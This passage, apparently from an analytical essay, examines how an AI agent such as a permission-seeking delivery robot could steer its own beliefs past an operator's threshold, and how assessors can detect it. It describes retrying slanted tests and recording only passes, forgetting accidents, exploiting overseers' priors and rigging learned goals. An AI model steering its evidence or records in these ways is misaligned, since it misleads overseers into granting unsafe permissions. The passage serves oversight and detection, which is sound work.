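This also guarantees the operator that if the short cut is unsafe, no schedule of tests gives the robot more than a one in six chance of permission. When the robot first reaches 0.8, the short cut must be at least four times as likely to be safe as unsafe. Safe short cuts account for at most 0.4 of the total probability, so unsafe ones that reach the threshold account for at most 0.1. That is a sixth of the 0.6 prior probability that the short cut is unsafe. The argument depends on the prior of 0.4 being reasonable and on the robot counting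 every test, including the failures.

### A coin that is sure to come out ahead

Some stopping rules seem to defeat the bound. Salow considers someone who wants to believe that a coin is biased towards heads, and who knows that it is either fair or biased that way. They decide to keep tossing until heads are in the lead, which is certain to happen eventually with either kind of coin. This seems to guarantee evidence of bias.

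Tossing a coin until heads take the lead does not guarantee a higher credence that the coin is biased towards heads, because a narrow lead after many tosses is evidence that the coin is fair. Suppose the biased coin lands heads 60% of the time and the prior credence in bias is 0.5. If the first toss is heads, the credence rises to about 0.55. If heads first take the lead at 50 heads and 49 tails, the credence falls to about 0.14, because a biased coin would be expected to produce a much larger lead by then. In this example, the credence rises if the lead arrives within nine tosses and falls if it arrives later.

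The investigator has an 82% chance of finishing with a higher credence than they started with, but that higher credence averages only 0.54. The other 18% of the time, their credence falls to an average of 0.32. The overall average is 0.5, as it has to be.

The stopping rule doesn't change how a Bayesian should read the tosses. Someone who saw 50 heads and 49 tails in a planned run of 99 would move to the same 0.14, because the stopping rule adds no information once the full sequence is known. The stopping rule does matter for classical significance tests. If a researcher repeats an ordinary 5% test after every new observation until the result is significant, it eventually will be, even when there is no effect. An operator who used such a test to grant permission could not rely on Ville's bound, because the operator's rule would not be a threshold on a Bayesian credence.

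The bound also does not protect an agent that departs from Bayes' rule. Azrieli and Das study a cautious updater that moves only part of the way from its prior to the correct posterior. Suppose the robot moved halfway. Passing a decisive test would take it from 0.4 to 0.7, which is not enough for permission, but running the same test again would take it to 0.85. A Bayesian would learn nothing from the second run. In *Dynamic Non-Bayesian Persuasion*, Kobayashi (2025) considers a broad class of updating rules and characterises those under which a persuader never gains or loses by splitting up the evidence. Under these rules, an agent that takes in several results one at a time ends with the same belief as one that takes them in together. Bayes' rule has this property, but the halfway rule does not. An assessor can therefore check for the fault by giving the agent the same evidence in one batch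 and in instalments and comparing the resulting credences.

### When a conclusion is foregone

In 1996 the statisticians Joseph Kadane and Mark Schervish and the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld asked whether a Bayesian could reason to a foregone conclusion by designing an experiment that is certain to raise its credence in a chosen hypothesis. They showed that this is impossible if the agent's probabilities are countably additive, meaning that the probability of an infinite list of separate possibilities is the sum of their individual probabilities. Some theorists require additivity only for finite lists, and a foregone conclusion can be possible with a prior that is merely finitely additive.

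An agent with a credence of 0.5 in hypothesis H is about to read a whole number printed by a machine. If H is true, the machine prints 1 with probability 1/2, 2 with probability 1/4, 3 with probability 1/8 and so on. If H is false, all whole numbers are equally likely. Infinitely many numbers cannot share the same positive probability, so each one has probability zero, even though the machine is certain to print one of them. Finite additivity permits this. Whatever number the agent reads, it had positive probability if H was true and zero probability if H was false, so the agent's credence in H rises to 1, as the agent could have predicted before looking.

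Rises and falls no longer balance because some of the agent's probability belongs to no particular result. Before looking, the agent gives the individual numbers probabilities of 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on, which add up to only 0.5. The other half is spread so thinly that no single number receives any of it. In *Avoiding foregone conclusions*, Goldstein (2001) calls the conclusion that such reasoning is possible "seemingly paradoxical". Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld point out that an agent with probabilities like these might rationally pay not to see the result of a free experiment, so Good's theorem fails for it as well.

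This is not a practical worry for the robot, which has two hypotheses and two possible results per trip, so the sums over any fixed number of trips are finite. The condition matters more for an agent whose prior spreads belief evenly over an unlimited range, as statisticians sometimes do for convenience. An assessor who finds such a prior should check that the agent's probabilities over possible results add up to 1 before trusting any of the limits above.

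### An overseer with a different prior

The robot's average posterior is 0.4 when calculated with its own probabilities. Suppose an overseer who knows the road gives the short cut only a 0.2 probability of being safe, and so considers the robot's 0.4 inflated. The overseer and the robot agree on how each test works but disagree about how likely it is to give a favorable result.

Kartik, Lee and Suen (2020), in *Information Validates the Prior*, prove that the more informative a test is in Blackwell's sense, the closer one Bayesian expects it to bring another's credence, on average, to the first Bayesian's prior. With only two hypotheses, as here, the theorem needs no further conditions on the priors or the tests.

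A worthless test leaves the robot's belief that the short cut is safe at 0.4, whatever the overseer believes. A decisive test moves it to 1 if the short cut is safe and to 0 if it isn't. The overseer thinks the short cut is safe with probability 0.2, so it expects the robot's belief to average 0.2 after this test. The overseer expects the slanted test to pass with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 1/6, or one in three. A pass moves the robot's belief to 0.8 and a failure moves it to 0, so the overseer expects an average of about 0.27.

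| Test | Robot's final credence, as the overseer expects it | Chance of permission, according to the robot | Chance of permission, according to the overseer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, or dry trips only | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| One rainy trip | 0.38 | 0 | 0 |
| Slanted test | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Decisive test | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

The robot expects to finish at 0.4 on average in every row. The overseer, however, expects weaker tests to leave more of the robot's optimism in place, and skipping the test to leave all of it. An agent that starts with an inflated prior can keep it by not gathering evidence, without ever updating incorrectly. The limit on steering therefore doesn't protect against a belief that was too high to begin with, and an assessor has to check separately where the prior came from.

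The theorem also applies in the other direction. The robot expects a decisive test to raise the overseer's credence from 0.2 to 0.4 on average. If the robot sincerely holds its prior and needs to convince the overseer, it has a reason to want good tests. Reluctance to test in front of a sceptic is therefore more suspicious than reluctance to test in private, provided that testing takes none of the robot's time or resources.

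The overseer can also work out their own credence from the robot's. *Bayesian Persuasion with Heterogeneous Priors* (Alonso and Câmara, 2016) shows that when two Bayesians have known priors and see the same result, one's posterior determines the other's, whichever experiment produced the result. When the robot reaches 0.8, the overseer reaches 0.6, and so still thinks there is a 40% chance that the short cut is unsafe. If the operator granted permission only when the overseer's credence reached 0.8, the robot's would have to reach about 0.91. The robot's best chance of permission would then fall from 0.5 to 0.44 by its own estimate, and from 0.33 to 0.25 by the overseer's.

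Alonso and Câmara show that disagreement can give someone a new reason to choose one test over another, although it does not add to the spreads of posteriors that a test can produce. In their example, a project has a value of 1, 1.5 or 2. A politician assigns these values probabilities of 0.85, 0.10 and 0.05, while a bureaucrat assigns them 0.10, 0.40 and 0.50. The bureaucrat expects a value of 1.7 and would work harder if they expected more. The politician thinks the bureaucrat's estimate is far too high but would like it to be higher still, and expects that a full test would lower it to 1.1 on average.

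The politician instead commissions a study that reveals only whether the value is 1.5. If it is not, the bureaucrat is left with 1 and 2, thinks 2 is more likely, and raises their estimate to 1.83. The politician gives this result a probability of 0.9 because they are fairly sure that the value is 1. They therefore expect the study to raise the bureaucrat's estimate to 1.8 on average, even though the bureaucrat updates perfectly and expects no change. If one part of an artificial agent chose the tests and another part with a different prior formed the beliefs, the first part could exploit the second in the same way. Treating the agent as both sender and receiver therefore requires the two roles to share a prior.

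Human overseers may underestimate how much a good test would correct the robot. Agranov and Detkova (2026), in *How People Think Others Update Beliefs*, asked participants to predict how another person's belief about a neutral or politically charged factual statement would change, given that person's prior and the accuracy of a source. When the two people shared a prior, participants expected no change on average, as the theory requires. When the priors differed, they correctly expected the other person to move towards their own view, but they expected an accurate source to cause little more movement than an inaccurate one. The participants were predicting people, not machines, but if overseers think about robots in the same way, they will see little difference between the rows for the slanted and the decisive test, and will not object strongly enough when the robot proposes the slanted one.

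### A limited average and an unlimited count

Correct updating limits the average of the agent's credences, but it does much less to limit how often they cross a threshold, especially if they start close to it. Suppose the robot investigates a hundred separate short cuts and starts with a credence of 0.79 for each. With decisive tests, it would get permission for about 79 of them, all safe. The robot could instead use tests that pass every safe short cut and 94% of the unsafe ones. These tests provide almost no information, but each pass raises the credence to 0.8. The robot would then get permission for about 99 short cuts, of which about 20 would be unsafe. Its average credence across all hundred short cuts would still be 0.79, and an auditor who recalculated every update would find no errors.

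## When the limit on steering fails

The bounds in the previous section hold for an agent that takes into account everything it knows about its evidence, including how it searched for that evidence. Derek Parfit describes a reader who tries to come to believe in God by reading believers and avoiding atheists. This reader seems to escape the bounds without making any mistake in reasoning. Saul Kripke, in a discussion of dogmatism, likewise assumed that people can protect a belief by avoiding the wrong books and the wrong company.

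Salow compares such a reader to a juror who has heard only the prosecution. The juror knew beforehand that the prosecutor would present only incriminating facts, and these are no more damning than she would expect from a one-sided case. She should therefore keep an open mind, though a stranger who took them for a fair sample of the facts would think the defendant guilty. If the defence then turns out weaker than she expected, she can reasonably conclude that the defendant is guilty, even if each fact the defence presented would suggest innocence on its own.

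Parfit's reader is in the same position as the juror. Anyone confident that a believer's book will contain impressive arguments must already believe that such arguments exist, and should have taken them into account. Salow can assume that the reader knows the search is slanted, because nobody slants a search on purpose without knowing it. That assumption is less safe for a machine in which one part chooses the evidence and another part updates on it.

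### Investigations that cannot lose

Salow defines an inquiry as biased toward a claim if the expected change in support for the claim is positive. This expectation uses the probabilities that the investigator's present evidence gives to the possible results. The definition considers only the evidence an inquiry yields, because if it also counted the resulting beliefs, hypnosis would be a biased inquiry.

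Titelbaum, in *Tell Me You Love Me*, describes an extreme case that he calls a no-lose investigation. An agent that is about to look into a claim has set one up if three conditions hold:

- The agent does not yet have justification for believing the claim.
- It knows that it will not finish with justification for believing the opposite.
- It knows that if the claim is true, it will finish with justification for believing it.

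In Titelbaum's example, the King of England has heard from an unreliable source that a visiting jester is a ladies' man. He orders the jester to spend the evening telling stories of his conquests, true ones if the rumour is true and convincing inventions if it is false. The jester obeys because disobedience means death, so the King knows that he will hear nothing against the rumour. If true stories could justify him in believing it, he would have obtained evidence for the rumour simply by ordering it. Titelbaum thinks this is absurd and rejects any theory of justification that allows it. He appeals to the old idea that an investigation which cannot undermine a conclusion cannot support it either.

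People can do the same thing without noticing. Titelbaum borrows an example from the philosopher Jonathan Vogel, in which Roxanne has never checked whether her car's fuel gauge works. Each day she reads the gauge, concludes that the tank is as full as it indicates, and notes that the gauge was right again. After a few months she has a perfect record of matches, but no reading could have produced a mismatch. An engineer makes the same mistake by checking a sensor against a map built from that sensor's readings.

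### Evidence that does not reveal itself

Externalism about evidence, a respectable theory, implies that some no-lose investigations work, even though they look worthless. According to externalists, when someone sees a red wall in good light, their evidence includes the fact that the wall is red. When someone looks at a white wall under a red lamp, their evidence includes only the fact that the wall looks red, and they can't tell that this evidence is weaker.

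This conflicts with what Salow calls the access principle. The principle says that if something is part of your evidence, your evidence entails that it is, and if something is not, your evidence entails that it is not. The second half fails for the person looking at the white wall, who lacks the evidence that the wall is red but cannot tell that they lack it.

Salow shows how the worrier from the popularity puzzle could exploit this. The worrier has a friend who knows the truth paint a white wall red if the worrier is popular, or shine a red light on it if not, and then looks at the wall. If the externalist is right, a popular worrier sees a red wall and gains conclusive evidence of being popular. An unpopular worrier learns only that the wall looks red, which was certain beforehand. Starting from a credence of 0.5 in being popular, the worrier either goes to 1 or stays at 0.5, so the expected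 credence after looking is 0.75.

Nobody would expect to learn anything about their popularity this way, and Salow concludes that the externalist has misdescribed the evidence. In support, he recalls his dentist telling him that he would know if he needed further treatment, which let him infer from a mild pain that he needed none. Similarly, if the worrier could tell a painted wall from a lit one, failing to recognise paint would be bad news. But if the worrier can't tell them apart, the worrier's only evidence from the painted wall is that it looks red.

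An externalist might answer that the popular worrier does gain evidence but can't tell that this has happened, and so has no reason to become more confident. Salow therefore constructs schemes that produce favourable evidence whatever the truth is, so that the investigator knows afterwards that favourable evidence arrived. Das gives a similar case with numbers. You are about to look at a wall and smell it, and you are 99% sure that it is both red and made of sandalwood. You assign a probability of 0.005 to the wall being white sandalwood under a red light, and 0.005 to it being red but made of ordinary wood smeared with sandalwood perfume. You know that at most one of your senses will mislead you.

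| The wall | Prior | What you learn, for an externalist | Credence afterwards that it is red sandalwood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red sandalwood | 0.99 | It is red and it is sandalwood | 1 |
| White sandalwood, red light | 0.005 | It is sandalwood | about 0.995 |
| Red ordinary wood, perfume | 0.005 | It is red | about 0.995 |

In the second row, you can rule out ordinary wood by smell but nothing by sight, so your credence is 0.99 / (0.99 + 0.005). The third row is the same with the senses swapped. Your credence rises in every case, so you could have predicted the rise before you looked.

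The proof of conservation fails here because it assumes that the possible results exclude one another. Das's three pieces of evidence overlap, since a wall can be both red and made of sandalwood. A red sandalwood wall is compatible with all three, so its probability rises whenever the evidence rules out another possibility, and no result lowers it.

Such a rise can cost you money. Das offers a choice between a ticket that pays 1 if the wall is red sandalwood and a sure payment of 0.9925. Before looking, you value the ticket at 0.99 and take the sure payment. After looking, you value the ticket at 0.995 or more and take the ticket. Looking would therefore lead you to give up 0.9925 for a ticket you currently value at 0.99, so you should refuse to look even though looking is free. Das proves that whenever a way of updating is certain to raise an agent's credence in some claim, someone can construct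 a similar pair of bets.

### What to give up

Salow and Das agree on most of the logic but disagree about which premise to abandon. Salow rejects the externalist account of evidence because it would allow biased inquiry, which he considers absurd. Das thinks that every way of ruling out biased inquiry has drawbacks, and that we may have to accept that free evidence is not always worth having.

Salow proves that inquiry can be biased only if the access principle can fail. The proof makes some idealising assumptions, including that the agent loses no information and that there are only finitely many things it might learn. He also shows how to turn any failure of access into a scheme like the painted wall. An externalist therefore cannot dismiss the wall as an unlucky example.

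Das replies that if evidence covers only how things seem, an infant who sees a hand for the first time can be confident that it is there only if she already thought illusions unlikely, and it is hard to say what could have justified her in that. Even limiting evidence to sensations does not guarantee access, because someone who expects scalding water from a tap may, for a few seconds, mistake an icy sensation for a hot one. Salow admits that he has no answer to scepticism and calls his own conclusion radical. In his thesis, *Access and anticipation*, Salow (2015) had proposed a compromise on which access sometimes fails but a rational agent can never anticipate the failure, so nobody could plan a search around it.

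A third way out is to change the updating rule. Gallow (2018), in *Updating for Externalists*, uses a game with a ball under one of three cups. You guess cup 2, and the host, who knows where the ball is, lifts an empty cup that you didn't guess. If all you learn is that cup 1 is empty, or that cup 3 is empty, Bayes' rule raises your credence in cup 2 from 1/3 to 1/2. If a friend puts the ball under cup 2 exactly when you are popular, your credence that you are popular must also rise to 1/2. Further rounds raise it to 2/3, then 4/5, then 8/9. Gallow calls this self-delusion and recommends that externalists replace Bayes' rule with one that never allows it.

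Most people will recognise the game as the Monty Hall problem, and the usual solution doesn't require a new rule. You also learn that the host chose to show you cup 1. If the ball is under cup 2, the host picks cup 1 half the time. If it is under cup 3, the host has to pick cup 1. The correct credence in cup 2 is therefore

(1/3 × 1/2) / (1/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 1) = 1/3

which is where it started. Gallow's externalist denies that you always have this extra fact as evidence.

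Most of this dispute doesn't arise for a machine. A camera and a chemical sensor would give the same readings for all three of Das's walls, so a program that has only those readings must end with the same credence each time. If the program updates on the readings and allows for trick lighting and perfume, it stays at 0.99. If it stores "the wall is red" as an established fact whenever the camera registers red, and does the same with the smell, it goes to 1 for all three. An assessor therefore has to find out what the program treats as given, but doesn't have to settle what evidence is.

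In *Rational Polarization*, Dorst defends a different exception, in which evidence is harder to interpret when it points one way than the other. Suppose you see a few letters with gaps between them and have to judge whether filling the gaps can make a word. You should be certain if you find one, but if you don't, you may have missed it, so Dorst thinks you should stay near 50%. Over many such puzzles, your average confidence that there is a word will predictably rise, even though you should expect each attempt to make you more accurate. Dorst uses this to explain how reasonable people can drift towards opposite political views.

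The exception depends on your being unsure how much a failed search should lower your credence. Suppose you knew that you find the word in half of the puzzles that have one. A failure should then lower your credence from 0.5 to 1/3, and your average credence across successes and failures would be 0.5 again. Engineers can often measure how much a robot's search misses, so they have less excuse for treating a failed search as almost no evidence than a person judging their own search does.

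### Selection neglect

The player who moves to 1/2 in the cup game ignores why the host showed that evidence. This is selection neglect, and it requires no special theory of evidence. Salow connects it with "what you see is all there is", Daniel Kahneman's phrase for people's habit of treating the facts in front of them as all the facts.

The delivery robot can exploit it with the slanted test from the previous section, which passes every safe short cut and one unsafe short cut in six. Suppose the robot can run the test up to four times, and the results on an unsafe short cut are independent. The robot stops at the first pass and records that pass as if it had run the test only once. If all four attempts fail, it records a single failure and its credence drops to 0.

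A safe short cut passes at the first attempt. For an unsafe one, the chance of at least one pass is

1 − (5/6)⁴ ≈ 0.52

so the robot records a pass with probability

0.4 + 0.6 × 0.52 ≈ 0.71

Someone who knew about the four attempts and saw only the recorded pass should have a credence of 0.4 / 0.71, or about 0.56, that the short cut is safe, but the robot records 0.8. Its recorded credence averages 0.71 × 0.8, or about 0.57, compared with a prior of 0.4. If the robot also left out the final failure and stayed at 0.4, the average would be about 0.68.

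| Attempts allowed | Chance of permission | Correct credence after a recorded pass | Average recorded credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.47 |
| 4 | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.72 |

Ville's inequality capped the chance of permission at 0.5, but the robot now exceeds that cap by trying again. The operator gains 1 from a safe short cut and loses 4 from an unsafe one. At those values, the slanted test had an expected value of zero for the operator when the robot ran it once. With four attempts, the expected value falls to about −0.84.

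The arithmetic in the log would still look correct. A single pass justifies 0.8, and the robot applied Bayes' rule to it correctly. But the robot used 1/6 as the chance that an unsafe short cut would produce this record, when the chance is actually 0.52. If the robot used 0.52, it would move to 0.56 after a pass, and its average would return to 0.4.

The failures the robot discarded were also its most valuable evidence. A safe short cut never fails this test, so a single failure proves that the short cut is unsafe. The probability that the short cut is safe should therefore be 0.8 after a pass on the first attempt but 0 after a pass on any later attempt, since the earlier attempts failed. An assessor who can ask only one more question should ask how many times the robot ran the test.

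### Forgetting

An agent can also handle its evidence correctly but later lose part of it. In an example from Salow, you ask a friend to tell you in a year that you are popular, knowing that you will have forgotten the request by then. When the friend tells you, you properly update on what seems to be a sincere remark. Salow sets such cases aside because the trick works only if, at some point, you don't know what is going on.

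Titelbaum has to make the same exception. He imagines someone who has evidence that memory-erasers exist and a good reason to discount that evidence. If the erasers exist, they will erase the memory of that reason, because they want people to be justified in believing in them. The person will then have a justified, true belief that the erasers exist. Nothing that happens will justify believing that they don't. This meets all three conditions for a no-lose investigation under any theory that lets one piece of evidence cancel another. Titelbaum therefore limits his claim to agents that know they will keep their relevant justification.

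The conservation theorem needs a similar restriction because it compares the prior with posteriors that build on everything the agent already knew. Suppose the delivery robot makes honest rainy trips and updates correctly after each one, but overnight it forgets every accident and its credence returns to what it was before the accident. If the robot starts at 0.4, a trip without an accident raises its credence to about 0.45, while a trip with an accident leaves it at 0.4 by the next morning. The average is about 0.45, which is higher than the starting credence.

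Over a series of trips the damage is much worse. Nine rainy trips without an accident raise the robot's confidence that the short cut is safe past 0.8, and that confidence can no longer fall between them. The robot is therefore sure to get permission eventually, even if the short cut is unsafe. If it is unsafe, getting permission would take about eleven trips on average, with about two accidents. Honest testing of an unsafe short cut reached the threshold only about 15% of the time.

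Forgetting can cause trouble even when it isn't selective, but selective forgetting makes the direction of the error in the robot's beliefs predictable. It does less harm if the robot knows about it. A robot that knew it forgot accidents could compare its odometer with the trips it remembered and treat every missing trip as an accident. An assessor should therefore check what the system deletes or summarises, and whether the part that updates its beliefs has access to the rule for deletion.

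### A wrong likelihood

The theorem averages over possible results using the agent's own probabilities. If those are wrong, the agent can expect no change in its beliefs while an informed observer predicts a large one. This can happen when the agent's model is misspecified, meaning its hypotheses do not include the truth, even if the agent remembers everything and hides nothing.

Suppose the robot's weather sensor reports drizzle as rain, and that drizzle is no more dangerous than dry weather. The robot thinks an unsafe short cut will cause an accident on 20% of drizzly trips, when the real figure is 1%. A drizzly trip without an accident then raises its credence that the short cut is safe from 0.4 to 0.45, though the credence should not change. Over nine drizzly trips, the robot has a 91% chance of having no accident and reaching a credence of 0.82, whether or not the short cut is safe.

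The robot's model treats drizzle and heavy rain as equally risky, so by that model the robot gains nothing by waiting for drizzle. But if its designers train its trip scheduler by trial and error, the scheduler may learn that tests in drizzle lead to permission more often, even if the part that forms beliefs never learns why. The robot then has the kind of internal disagreement that the politician exploited in the bureaucrat, except that one part of the robot is mistaken about how the test works.

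The program that treated "the camera reports red" as "the wall is red" had the same type of fault, since it gave zero probability to a misleading report. A likelihood of zero is the most dangerous error because it reduces a possibility's credence to zero, and Bayes' rule can never raise it again. Failed predictions may reveal milder errors, but a robot that drives only in drizzle will encounter few of them.

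### Hypotheses that actions make true

So far the robot has asked about a fixed fact. Some hypotheses depend on what the agent does, and the agent can raise its credence in them by changing the truth. In Salow's example, someone who wonders whether they will ever develop lung cancer can make it more likely by taking up smoking. He excludes such cases because their topic is unusual and nothing is wrong with the inquiry.

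Suppose the robot is asking whether the council will have drained the short cut by spring. The chance is 0.7 if the robot reports standing water and 0.2 if it doesn't. Deciding to report correctly raises its credence to 0.7. Conservation still holds after that decision, so the average of its possible later credences, weighted by their probabilities, must be 0.7. But conservation doesn't limit the decision itself, through which the robot chose an average of 0.7 rather than 0.2.

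Making a hypothesis true by acting on it is harmless when the result is good. It is less harmless when a manager suspects that a new employee is unreliable, gives them no responsibility, and watches them lose interest in the job. The manager's belief ends up true and well supported, so checking it against the facts will not reveal what went wrong. An assessor should instead ask whether the hypothesis would have been true if the agent had acted differently.

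For agents that learn their own goals, Armstrong and colleagues address this concern with their unriggability condition, which requires that no choice of actions shift the expected goal. One of their simulations violates it. A child knows that both parents would tell it to become a doctor, but if it asks neither, its goal stays an even mixture of medicine and banking, where rewards are easier to get. It therefore avoids both parents and goes for the money, which is worth 4.9 by its mixed goal and −0.1 by the goal it would have learned. An agent can also meet the condition and still manipulate its goal. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is supposed to win with that colour. Before the toss, the agent can arrange to be rewarded when the other side wins. Each colour still has an even chance of being the one the agent must help to win, so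 the expected goal hasn't changed, but the agent now only has to lose. Armstrong and colleagues rule this out with a stronger condition, which requires that facts about the environment settle the goal whatever the agent does.

### The averaging check

An assessor can turn the theorem into a test for questions about a fixed fact. Philosophers call the requirement that an agent's present credence match its expected future credence "reflection", after a principle of Bas van Fraassen's. Gallow defines a way of updating as unbiased if it meets this requirement when each possible posterior is weighted by the chance that the agent will actually adopt it. An assessor can estimate those chances by simulation and check whether the weighted average matches the agent's present credence.

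The assessor checks the delivery robot by simulating many short cuts, 40% of them safe to match the robot's prior. In each run the robot chooses its own tests, decides when to stop and keeps its own records. The assessor then averages the final credences. If the robot ran the slanted test once and recorded the result, the average over a hundred runs would fall between about 0.32 and 0.48 in 95% of checks. The robot that allows itself four attempts would average about 0.57, so a hundred runs would usually be enough to detect the problem. The robot that forgets its accidents would end every run at about 0.82.

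The simulation must not take its accident rates from the robot's own model. If it does, the credence of a robot that applies Bayes' rule correctly will average 0.4, however wrong the rates are. For the robot that tests in drizzle, the assessor needs an independent figure for the accident rate in drizzle. With the true rate of 1%, the robot's credence after nine trips averages about 0.76. If no simulator is available, the assessor can use old cases, provided that somebody later established whether each one was safe and the robot's prior was a fair estimate of how many were.

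Errors in opposite directions can cancel in the average, so the assessor should also group the runs by final credence. About 80% of the short cuts to which the robot gives a credence of 0.8 should be safe, but with four attempts only 56% are. Grouping the runs would also detect a robot that had swapped its conclusions between safe and unsafe short cuts, which could leave the average unchanged, as in the chess example.

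A failed check shows that the robot handled its evidence wrongly, but not that it meant to. A carelessly written logging program that keeps only the last result would produce the same 0.57 as a deliberate attempt to win permission. Dorst would add that if the evidence is ambiguous, a predictable rise need not be a mistake. In reply, an assessor can ask how often the robot misses what it is searching for, and whether it has allowed for those misses.

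Passing the check does not rule out biased experimentation either. A robot still averages exactly 0.4 if it runs the slanted test once instead of the decisive one, or if it makes only dry trips. The check also takes the prior as given, so a robot that started with an inflated credence would pass in a simulation built around that credence. Finally, the assessor has to count every run the robot starts, including those it abandons, or the check will itself involve selection neglect.

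## Telling steered beliefs from ordinary under-exploration

A robot that fails the averaging check may have no preference about what it believes. Any agent that keeps returning to options that have given high rewards collects plenty of data about those options and very little about others, and its estimates can then drift in a predictable direction. So an assessor who finds lopsided data has to consider ordinary under-exploration, in which the agent tries too few options because trying more would mean giving up reward, as well as biased experimentation.

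### The hot stove effect

*Adaptation as Information Restriction* (Denrell and March, 2001) describes how an agent that repeats what worked and drops what failed will correct its overestimates but not its underestimates. Mark Twain observed the same pattern in a cat that sits on a hot stove lid and afterward avoids cold ones too. The agent keeps trying the options it thinks are good, so it finds out if it has overrated them, but it has stopped trying the options it underrates.

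Suppose the delivery robot had no interest in permission and used whichever road had gone better so far. If the short cut is unsafe but the first few rainy trips go well, the robot keeps driving it and soon finds out that it is unsafe. If the short cut is safe but the first trip happens to end in an accident, the robot goes back to the old road and never learns that it was unlucky.

Denrell and March find that this bias works particularly against risky and novel options. It weakens if the agent learns slowly, imprecisely or with a poor memory, but such an agent also takes longer to give up options that really are bad.

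The overview *Hot Stove Effect* applies the idea to distrust. Someone who wrongly thinks that other people can't be trusted avoids them, and so never sees the evidence that would correct the belief. But the effect isn't universal. In *The road not taken* (2026), participants chose between two identical options after the experimenters had rigged the early results to make one look better. The false belief lasted when the good outcome was escaping something unpleasant, but not when it was winning money.

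### Two draws from a fair option

An option pays +1 or −1 with equal chance, so its true average is 0. One learner quits if its first draw is a loss, and another quits if its first draw is a win. Otherwise, each draws once more. Each learner then reports the average of the payoffs it saw. The table lists both draws even when a learner quits before seeing the second.

| First draw, second draw | Chance | Estimate if it quits after a loss | Estimate if it quits after a win |
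|---|---|---|---|
| +1, +1 | 1/4 | +1 | +1 |
| +1, −1 | 1/4 | 0 | +1 |
| −1, +1 | 1/4 | −1 | 0 |
| −1, −1 | 1/4 | −1 | −1 |
| Average | | −0.25 | +0.25 |

Both learners counted every payoff correctly. Their error comes from taking a plain average of a sample whose size depended on the payoffs in it. The learner that quits after a loss stops if its first payoff is −1, so that loss is its whole sample, but it averages a first +1 with a second payoff. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, proves the general result that the expected average is too low if a better start leads to more sampling, and too high if it leads to less.

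The direction of the error therefore depends on when sampling stops, so it is a poor guide to motive. The learner that quits after a win may have stopped because it got the good news it wanted. It may also have stopped just to save time, as a buyer might when testing a supplier only until satisfied.

Pooling the raw draws removes the error. If 1,000 learners follow the quit-after-a-loss rule, they make about 1,500 draws between them, and the wins and losses balance. An assessor with many complete histories can therefore recover the truth by counting every draw, rather than every learner, equally. This isn't possible with only one robot's history.

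### Averages from algorithms that seek reward

Statisticians study the problem using multi-armed bandits, in which an agent repeatedly picks from a set of options with unknown payoffs. *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (Nie, Tian and colleagues, 2017) proves that under two conditions, the average recorded for every option is, in expectation, at or below its true value. The first condition is that a better record never makes the agent less likely to pick an option, other things being equal. The second is that when the agent passes over an option, that option's past results don't affect which of the others it picks. Many standard algorithms meet both conditions.

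In a small example, two options each succeed half the time. The agent tries each once and gives its third try to the one that did better, with ties going to the first option. The expected recorded success rate is about 0.44 for both, so on average the agent underrates even the option it favours in ties.

Rules for stopping or for choosing what to report can instead bias estimates upward. *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?* (2019) considers an agent that stops at its first success. If each try has a 0.5 chance of success, the agent's recorded success rate averages about 0.69. Real data often combine a downward bias from how the agent sampled with an upward bias from when it stopped.

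An algorithm can even appear to have preferences that nobody gave it. Haupt and Narayanan (2026), in *Algorithmic Risk Aversion and Recommendation-Mediated Demand*, study a common algorithm that usually picks the option with the best average so far and occasionally picks at random. It chooses between a sure payoff of 0 and a noisy option that also averages 0. Under standard conditions on how fast the random picks die out, the algorithm ends up taking the sure payoff almost every time, because it undersamples the noisy option after bad luck. An observer might mistake this for risk aversion that its designers built in.

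Haupt and Narayanan restore neutrality by giving extra weight to payoffs from options the algorithm was unlikely to pick, or by adding a bonus for options it has rarely tried. In their simulations, making the estimates fully unbiased overcorrects, so the algorithm prefers the noisy option.

More data reduces these errors only slowly. Wang, Chen and Lu (2026), in *Sharp Characterization of Bias in Post-Bandit Inference*, analyse UCB1, a standard algorithm that already adds such a bonus. Relative to ordinary sampling error, the bias for any option that isn't the single best shrinks in proportion to 1/√(log T), where T is the number of rounds. Going from a thousand rounds to a million therefore cuts this relative bias by only about 30%. The bias distorts conclusions most when several options tie for best, because it is then roughly as large as the sampling error. An algorithm that explores more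 has less bias but earns less reward.

### A pessimistic majority of correct updaters

These results apply to agents that take plain averages. An agent that updates by Bayes' rule passes the averaging check even when early outcomes determine how much it samples. But Denrell proves that most such agents can still end up too pessimistic.

In Denrell's simulation, the true values of the options are spread symmetrically around zero, and each learner knows this. Each learner draws two payoffs, then ten more if its belief is positive but only one more if it is negative. With fairly noisy payoffs, about 58% of the learners finish with a negative belief, although only half of the options have negative values. The average belief is still zero because the pessimists stopped early and hold mild views, while the optimists kept sampling and often reached stronger ones.

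An assessor who counted the robots that ended up pessimistic, instead of averaging their credences, would see a slant here and might wrongly suspect a fault in the updating. Denrell makes a similar point about people. A firm that underrates a university's graduates may have hired fewer of them after early hires did poorly, without any motivated reasoning.

### Learning only from accepted cases

Reward-seeking can also lead to overestimates. In *Adaptive Data Debiasing through Bounded Exploration*, Yang, Liu and Naghizadeh (2021) study decision-makers such as banks, which learn whether an applicant repays only if they grant the loan. The bank accepts applicants who score above a threshold and uses the accepted cases to estimate where the scores of good and bad borrowers lie. Yang and colleagues prove that a bank that never accepts anyone below its threshold ends up overestimating the scores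 of both groups.

Suppose the scores of people who would default are spread evenly from 500 to 700, with an average of 600. A bank that lends only above 650 sees defaulters who average 675. If it raises its threshold in response, the next defaulters it sees will average even higher.

The theorem is about overestimating a score, not a payoff, so it doesn't imply that the bank overrates its loans. In lending, the score itself decides whether a case enters the data, whereas in the two-draw example past results decided how many more draws to make. The robot would make the same mistake as the bank if it drove the short cut only on days when the surface felt firm, and then averaged the firmness readings from those trips.

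The bank can correct its estimates by accepting some low scorers at random, but only if it also samples high scorers at the same rate. If it included all of its high scorers and only a few low scorers, its estimates would still be too high.

### Priors that block the test

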